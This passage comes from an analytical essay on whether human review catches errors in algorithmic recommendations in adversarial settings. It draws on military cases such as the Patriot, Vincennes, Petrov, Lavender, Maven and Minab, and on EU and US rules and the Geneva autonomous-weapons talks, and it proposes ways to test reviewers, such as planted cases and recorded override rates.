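The judges mostly decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The call workers had a caller's account and a full set of records. That difference probably explains part of why the results on overrides are encouraging in one study and not in the other. The call workers could also see that a zero was wrong by looking at the file, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will miss court next month.

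Incentives affect overrides too. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for instance because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, so the judges' decisions had not become more accurate.

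Neither setting had a determined opponent. Parents and defendants may want a low score, but they can't edit a county database or erase an arrest. The fault in Allegheny's tool put a wrong score next to correct records, which is about the easiest kind of error for a reviewer to catch. An opponent would also try to falsify the records.

### A Patriot battery, a cruiser and a bunker

Military accidents come closer to an adversarial setting, and official inquiries have documented some in detail. These cases don't support a simple rule to trust machines more or to trust them less.

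During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering weapons from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent happened to match them. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query to the Tornado's identification equipment and got no answer, probably because the equipment had failed.

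The crew had about a minute to decide. Poor communications left them knowing little about the airspace beyond what their own screen showed. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real missiles had been rare. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war almost everything in the sky was friendly. The payment screen has the same base-rate problem,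 since almost all the customers it checks are honest.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. His equipment was probably still picking up signals from the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used.

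The captain had less than four minutes from first hearing of a possible threat to deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role, since the crew expected an attack by an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis had the correct altitude and code, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft they implied. Kahn and colleagues' description of the system as having identified the aircraft as civilian is therefore slightly overstated.

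Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov had a few minutes to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the system was new. In a 2013 BBC interview, he added that radar operators had seen nothing, but that his instructions were to rely on the computer. He put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

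The evidence for this case is weaker than for the other two, because no official inquiry is public and most of the details come from accounts Petrov himself gave years later. It is also uncertain what his superiors would have done with a different report.

An instruction to trust the system more might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but it would not have helped the Patriot crews and would have made Petrov's judgment worse. Petrov had information from outside the system and some idea of what a real attack would look like, which the Patriot crews lacked. The Vincennes crew had better information on their own consoles but interpreted it to fit what they expected. All of these people feared an opponent, but as far as anyone knows, no opponent caused any of the errors.

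An opponent did cause a failure in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), soldiers at Port Shuaiba had been sheltering since 7am when loudspeakers announced an "all clear" at about 9.38. They took off their protective gear, and about 20 minutes later an Iranian drone that no radar had detected hit their command post, killing six soldiers. The Army's heavily redacted review concludes that the Army made every effort to protect them, but some soldiers' sworn statements conflict with that. Human review of alerts couldn't have helped, because the drone set off no alert.

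### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claim that targets were approved without proper review comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It describes Lavender, a system that reportedly scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

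One of the six said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army approved wide use of the system after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were right. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The reported check could catch very few of those mistakes. If, hypothetically, 5% of the people marked in error were women, even a careful reviewer who checked only the target's sex would correct just 5% of the system's errors. The sample was a sensible precaution, but it measured accuracy at only one moment. Phones change hands in a war, and a militant who knows that his phone identifies him has a good reason to give it to somebody else.

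The Israeli military disputes the account. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two sides contradict each other more about what the software does than about review, because on review the military described its rules and the officer described his own practice. Outsiders can't tell from one officer's 20 seconds what was typical, or from a rule requiring an independent examination whether the examinations took place. The approval logs might settle this, if they exist, but they aren't open to outsiders.

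### Maven and five thousand targets a day

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Its general role in the war is therefore well established, though its effect on the quality of decisions remains unclear.

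The most widely repeated figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity, not the number of strikes. If people spent ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets a day would require about 21 reviewers working eight hours each, and 5,000 would require about 104. With only 21 reviewers, 5,000 targets a day would leave about two minutes for each.

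Manson also described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. The account illustrates how a reviewer's trust grows while a system seems to be working, but it concerns one man and reaches the reader through a journalist and then a summary of an interview. GZERO Media doesn't place him in the Iran war or say whether the targets he accepted were right.

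An article in War on the Rocks gives another common figure, about 86 seconds per decision, by dividing 24 hours by the thousand strikes reported for the first day of the war. The tempo was certainly high, but this calculation can't show how long anyone spent on a target. The result would be the time available if one person made every decision in turn, on the day. With 50 officers working in parallel, each decision could take 72 minutes, and planners prepare many targets in advance.

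Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then, and recognising objects is only one of its uses. The same article quotes a Ukrainian, Matviyuk, who said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

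Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). That can be true even if the humans click "accept" every time. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

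### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

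The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. That database still listed the site as a military facility seven years later.

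In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. The New York Times, quoted by FlowingData (2026), reported that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told reporters that the causes included overreliance on AI, old intelligence, rushed planning and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. No member of those teams had reviewed the site.

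The officials claim that some staff at Central Command, which ran the strikes, over-relied on Maven by expecting it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, which it didn't do. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. If both the officials and Palantir are right, the staff relied on a check that Palantir didn't think it was providing. After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the underlying intelligence. Nobody has published evidence that Maven malfunctioned or that software chose the school on its own.

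The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a somewhat different account from CNN's sources. They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts came from a different system, or if they appeared at an earlier stage and staff later relied on Maven. If no warning appeared, the software needs one, but if people dismissed warnings to save time, adding another may not help much.

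All of this evidence is weaker than the number of headlines suggests, because many outlets repeat one Bloomberg investigation, which rests on anonymous officials describing a report that the public can't read. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October the Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing, while advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections. The officials may be right, but they, the Pentagon and Palantir all have an interest in where the blame falls. Some details are also hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, but images from 2018 already showed the school's football pitch.

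Nothing in these reports suggests that Iran deceived anyone. The building's use changed and the database wasn't updated, which is ordinary drift. An explanation of the target would not have prevented the error, since the building was in fact included because it was "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility". The age of the listing would have been more useful, as a crude measure of uncertainty. A reviewer with a recent image and permission to delay the list would also have been more useful.

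### A warning that the defenders dismissed

In at least one well-documented case in cyber defence, a system correctly detected a real opponent. In late 2013 criminals got into the network of the American retailer Target and stole about 40 million payment card numbers. A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee concluded that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings from its security software that attackers were installing malware. The company acknowledged that its team had looked at some of the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. Target learned of the theft when the Justice Department contacted it in December.

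The reviewers had days to decide, so lack of time doesn't explain the decision. Frequent false alarms, the problem Axelsson described, may be a better explanation. Target said its systems logged a vast number of technical events every week. Target had reportedly switched off a function that could delete malware automatically. That function would have stopped the malware without human approval, but it would also have deleted some harmless files.

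Banks ought to have the best records, since they can compare each reviewer's decisions with later complaints. But they seldom publish them, partly because thieves could read them. European authorities publish fraud totals but not the rate at which reviewers override alerts. The small studies of three fraud analysts are therefore better evidence on payment reviewers than anything published about the far larger number of decisions banks make every day.

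### What an accident report leaves out

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they rarely record the errors that reviewers stopped. Suppose two armies each receive 1,000 recommendations and each strike five wrong targets. Inquiries into those strikes would probably not show whether one army's reviewers had stopped many more errors than the other's.

| Invented figures | First army | Second army |
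|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers stop | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong targets struck | 5 | 5 |
| Share of errors stopped | 90% | 50% |

Investigators would find the same five disasters in both armies, and human review would have failed in every one. They couldn't tell from those cases that the first army has excellent reviewers and a bad system. Petrov's decision is famous partly because rejected warnings so rarely become public.

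Mistaken rejections are even harder to find. If an officer refuses to strike a real missile launcher, the launcher may fire the next day without anyone connecting the two events. A record of only wrong strikes omits these cases, so caution appears to do no harm.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 2019 note about the school in Minab seems decisive now, but the published reports don't give how many thousands of similar notes analysts had written or how many turned out to matter. They also don't give how many targets carried alerts about old intelligence. If 20 of the first 1,000 did, ignoring an alert was reckless, but if 800 did, a planner could learn very little from one about any particular site, and the failure was to launch a campaign with a database that out of date.

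Neither the American military, which uses Maven, nor the Israeli military, which uses Lavender, has published how often its reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A low rejection rate, such as 2%, could mean either that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers are not checking its recommendations. To find out which, a military would need to audit reviews at random or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. It could publish the results without naming targets.

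Inquiries are better at reconstructing how a particular decision went wrong. War on the Rocks cites a 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which pieced together what the analysts had seen and assumed. The British board of inquiry did the same for the Tornado and found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, a fault that could be fixed. An investigator can do this for a predictive system only if the military records what the screen showed, when the data were last checked and how long the reviewer looked.

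## Legal and military rules and the arguments behind them

The law partly determines whether an organisation keeps such records or has anyone examine a prediction before acting on it. The European Union has detailed rules on explanation and human review, but they exclude most uses in which an opponent is trying to cause errors. Military rules cover more of those uses but are much vaguer.

### European data protection law

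Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. That review might not happen until after the decision is made.

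Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision therefore still counts as "solely" automated if a person is employed just to click "accept".

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

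Under this test, a low override rate can have legal consequences. If a bank's staff follow 98% of an agency's low scores, the scores may be good, but the figure is also evidence that the bank draws strongly on them. Because the test concerns influence rather than accuracy, a lender could in principle look more independent by overriding more scores, even if most of its overrides were mistakes.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court explained what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be, which is close to a counterfactual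 explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the details to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The GDPR has no general exemption for fraud detection. Under its preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring, so a bank's position depends on that law and on how seriously the decision affects the customer. Holding a payment for an hour may not be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing an account probably is. The GDPR does not cover national security.

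Payment law can also leave no time for human review. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant euro transfer has to arrive within ten seconds. A reviewer who needs three minutes can't examine it first, so in practice software has to decide whether to send or refuse it.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the GDPR, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this requirement is weakened because the Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether awareness makes them better at rejecting wrong advice. A separate article requires organisations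 that use the systems to give reviewers training, authority and support.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after certain high-risk systems have contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help someone challenge an error, but it doesn't stop the organisation from acting on a mistaken decision.

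Neither article has had much effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so its formal start date apparently remains 2 August 2026. But that chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on Article 86 much before December 2027.

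The exemptions limit the Act more than the delay does. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. The list also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Articles 14 and 86 therefore generally don't apply to payment fraud screening, intrusion detection, intelligence forecasting or military targeting.

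One reason for these gaps is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Another is that detailed explanations of fraud alerts would help thieves. The Act covers some police and border uses, where suspects may well try to deceive a system. But for most adversarial uses, European law lets banks and governments decide whether a person must review a prediction.

### American military and intelligence rules

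The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate. The directive is more specific about testing, and requires developers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Tests must therefore include attacks as well as ordinary use.

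President Trump ordered an update in a June 2026 memo that also tells the military to adopt AI faster, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need a more limited update, and notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic sought assurances by contract that the military wouldn't use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

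The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished document in which the Pentagon envisions moving from systems where a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter is about the future and doesn't permit removing reviewers now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

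In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover decision-support systems. It applies to weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, whereas these systems produce a list of targets and a person orders the strike. Policymakers have paid little attention to decision-support systems because they assume that the person's judgement remains intact, although the software has already narrowed that person's options.

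The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a related problem in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. Software can combine analysis steps that different people used to carry out, until the only human role left is to approve or reject a plan. Suppose, for illustration, that five people each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error. About 17% of errors would get past all five. If only the last person remained, 70% would get through, although a human would still make the final decision.

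Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision-support systems. They also propose naming one accountable person for each engagement, requiring legal reviews and readable logs, and having operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. At Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, this last step would take about 417 reviewers working eight hours a day, assuming four stages of ten minutes each (invented figures). With fewer reviewers, the military would have to produce fewer targets or hurry the reviews.

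The existing law of war applies to the people who use these systems. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The ICRC considers it unlikely that relying on a single system's output would satisfy the duty to assess the available information. This is probably the strongest existing requirement for independent evidence before a strike, but people can disagree widely about what was "feasible" for a commander who had ten minutes.

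Intelligence analysts have more exact rules about uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015, assigns words to seven ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for instance, and "very likely" 80% to 95%. Analysts must also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

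Separating likelihood from confidence is useful in adversarial settings. An analyst could report that a building is very likely a headquarters, then add that her confidence is low because the only image is two years old. A single score of 85% would hide her low confidence. The directive also lists the age of information and possible deception as factors in a source's quality. However, it governs analysts' reports, not scores on a targeting screen, and it doesn't stop a commander from acting on a low-confidence judgement.

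### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

A group of governmental experts did most of the drafting. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, countries should limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. They should also test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The draft would prohibit using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. This rule might be demanding, since the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can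 fail in ways no test can anticipate and that enemies will deliberately behave unpredictably.

The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Like Directive 3000.09, it therefore leaves out a system that recommends 5,000 targets to officers who approve all of them.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chairman called the result monumental at a later UN meeting, the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, according to an automatic transcript. Austria was less happy, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and the report had lost important paragraphs. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form. Turkey said, in another UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement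 create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Under that reading, a country could endorse the text without changing its practices.

The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not authorize them to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

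Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. According to bdnews24 (2026), the United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, while others see gaps in accountability because that law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians. But it doesn't set a minimum time for review or require anyone to record how often reviewers reject a recommendation, so outsiders have trouble telling whether an army complied.

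### The case for requiring a person

The most practical argument for human review is that people have information the model lacks, as call workers in Allegheny County did when they opened a family's original records. This argument supports review only if the reviewer has a source of such information.

People also make different errors from machines, so a human reviewer can be useful even if they make more errors than the system. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer, judging separately, is wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. They disagree in 14%, and those cases can go to a third check without anyone having to decide in advance whether the system or the reviewer is better.

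An opponent's effect on this independence depends on his method. Invisible changes to a photograph and the ring attack on KataGo fool machines but would fool few people. A good inflatable tank may fool both, and so may a customer persuaded to insist that her payment is genuine. Showing the reviewer the system's answer first also makes the reviewer's errors more like the system's, as happened in the experiment on photographs of meals.

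Another argument is that someone has to be responsible. The ICRC holds that only people can make the legal judgements an attack requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that they can't transfer responsibility for those judgements to software. Even governments that oppose a treaty mostly accept this principle. A named person can also explain a decision to an inquiry and has a reason to be careful. But responsibility improves decisions only if that person can prevent or correct errors.

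According to the argument from respect, a person should consider someone's individual case before an organisation refuses him a loan or kills him, whether or not this makes the decision more accurate. The GDPR reflects part of this idea by letting people put their own side. The argument is harder to apply to targeting, because the person affected has no chance to speak, and a 20-second check that he is male shows him very little respect. People who accept the argument also have to decide how many extra errors they would tolerate for the sake of review. If review made a system less accurate, some would say that the people wrongly killed as a result were owed more respect than the review gave them.

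### Legitimacy, blame and delay

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies make things worse because officials can justify a flawed system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its errors.

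In Poland's job centres, for example, software was used from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The reported reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Those reasons suggest that many clerks weren't really reviewing the software's choices, which the low figure alone wouldn't prove.

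Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. This is a good remedy for a welfare office, but it is harder to apply to targeting software because publishing the evidence could help the enemy. A parliamentary committee could, however, examine the evidence in private.

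The Allegheny records suggest that review can still be worthwhile under the right conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the reviewer of individual cases as only one layer of oversight. Developers watch for drift across many cases, and compliance staff can force them to retrain a system. An opponent's new trick may look like one odd payment to the reviewer, and only people who see thousands of payments may notice the pattern. Green's argument is therefore very strong against rules that require only a person's presence, but weaker against rules that require proof that the layers together catch errors.

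In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the human operator can absorb the blame for an accident as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on operators who had only partial control over a complicated system.

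This is a problem for the proposal to name one accountable person for each engagement. If that person had only two minutes and a summary, naming her mainly settles whom to blame. Gaube and colleagues also warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. One reply is to name someone more senior. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes a named owner for the safety of the whole system, with agreed failure thresholds at which its use must stop. That owner can hire more reviewers or reduce the number of recommendations, which a junior officer can't. Armies could name both people, as long as investigators establish what the reviewer could see and refuse before they blame her.

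The military objection is that waiting kills people too. The new American doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Whether review before a strike saves lives depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears. Leaving aside right strikes that the reviewer wrongly refuses, review saves lives if

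*e* × *c* × deaths from a wrong strike > (1 − *e*) × *q* × deaths that a right strike prevents,

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *q* is the chance that the target fires or escapes during the review.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer catches half of its errors, a wrong strike kills ten people and a right one saves five. Review then saves lives if *q* is below about 11%. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of the right strikes, the limit falls to about 6%. For a missile that will land in 30 seconds, *q* is far above both limits, so the objection is convincing for air defence. For a building that has been on a target list for seven years, *q* is normally far below both.

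Even in air defence, people can exercise judgement in advance by limiting where and when a weapon may fire automatically. In 2003, commanders could have reconsidered the Patriot batteries' largely automatic operation before any crew had only a minute to decide. Slowing down can also be a military technique, and the ICRC cites US Army guidance that recognises "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

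The argument about adversaries' speed is harder to answer, because an army that always waits for human review could lose to one that doesn't. But speed also helps an enemy who discovers which decoy fools an unreviewed system, because he can use it hundreds of times before anyone notices.

### Making review testable

Most of these arguments depend on whether the reviewer can catch errors, so a useful rule would require evidence that she can. Kasneci and Kasneci call review by someone who lacks the practical capacity to judge independently "fictional human oversight". They propose minimum review times, access to primary evidence, clear ways to override or escalate, and regular measurement. The ICRC asks for much the same in general terms, including time to deliberate and a way to check an output against another source. These are proposals, not reports of trials, but people have tried several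 of the measures elsewhere.

| Condition | Where people have tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | A 30-second wait, one of three designs in the experiment on meals | The designs together reduced reliance on wrong advice but didn't improve overall accuracy |
| Independent evidence | Call workers with the original records | They noticed many scores that were too low, but few that were too high |
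| Authority to refuse | Polish job centres | Clerks changed 0.58% of results |
| Planted test cases | X-ray screening at airports | They measure how well screeners find known threats |
| Recorded overrides | Bail judges | About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm |

None of these was a trial of all the conditions together, and none shows what one condition adds when the others are in place. The call workers had time, records and authority. The clerks had authority but apparently neither the time nor the backing to use it.

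A minimum review time is the easiest condition to write into a rule, and it limits how many targets an army can approve with a given staff, however many its software can produce. But the time helps little if reviewers see only the system's summary, which may show no sign of a mistake. They also need evidence from a source the system didn't use, or at least the original records behind the summary.

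A reviewer's authority depends on how hard it is for her to refuse a recommendation. If she must write a justification to reject one but can accept it with a click, the procedure pushes her towards accepting. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest having operators justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. Requiring this for approvals as well as refusals would remove the imbalance, though reviewers in a hurry might start pasting in the same sentence each time.

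Planted cases have the longest history. Software at many airports inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Such tests may also keep screeners alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. A fraud reviewer who almost never sees an error is in a similar position to the volunteers who rarely saw a target.

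Airports also show the limits of the method. American checkpoints were already using planted images in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers carried the items on their bodies, where no image of a bag would have shown them. To learn how it would do against an opponent, an organisation needs people who invent new ways to get past its checks, as well as a library of known ones. In targeting, it would also need a reliable way to block strikes on planted false targets.

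Planted cases also help to interpret override rates, because a low rate can mean either a good system or careless review. Suppose reviewers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and later checks show that 16 of those overrides were right. If the reviewers catch 40% of planted errors, the system probably made about 16 / 0.4, or 40, errors, and they missed about 24. If they catch 80%, the system probably made about 20 errors, and they missed about four.

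If an opponent's errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, more got through than this calculation suggests. The estimate also needs a fair number of planted cases. With 100 planted cases and a catch rate of about 40%, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The invented bank could collect that many cases in a day. An army that planted one a day would need more than three months, and the enemy might have changed methods by then.
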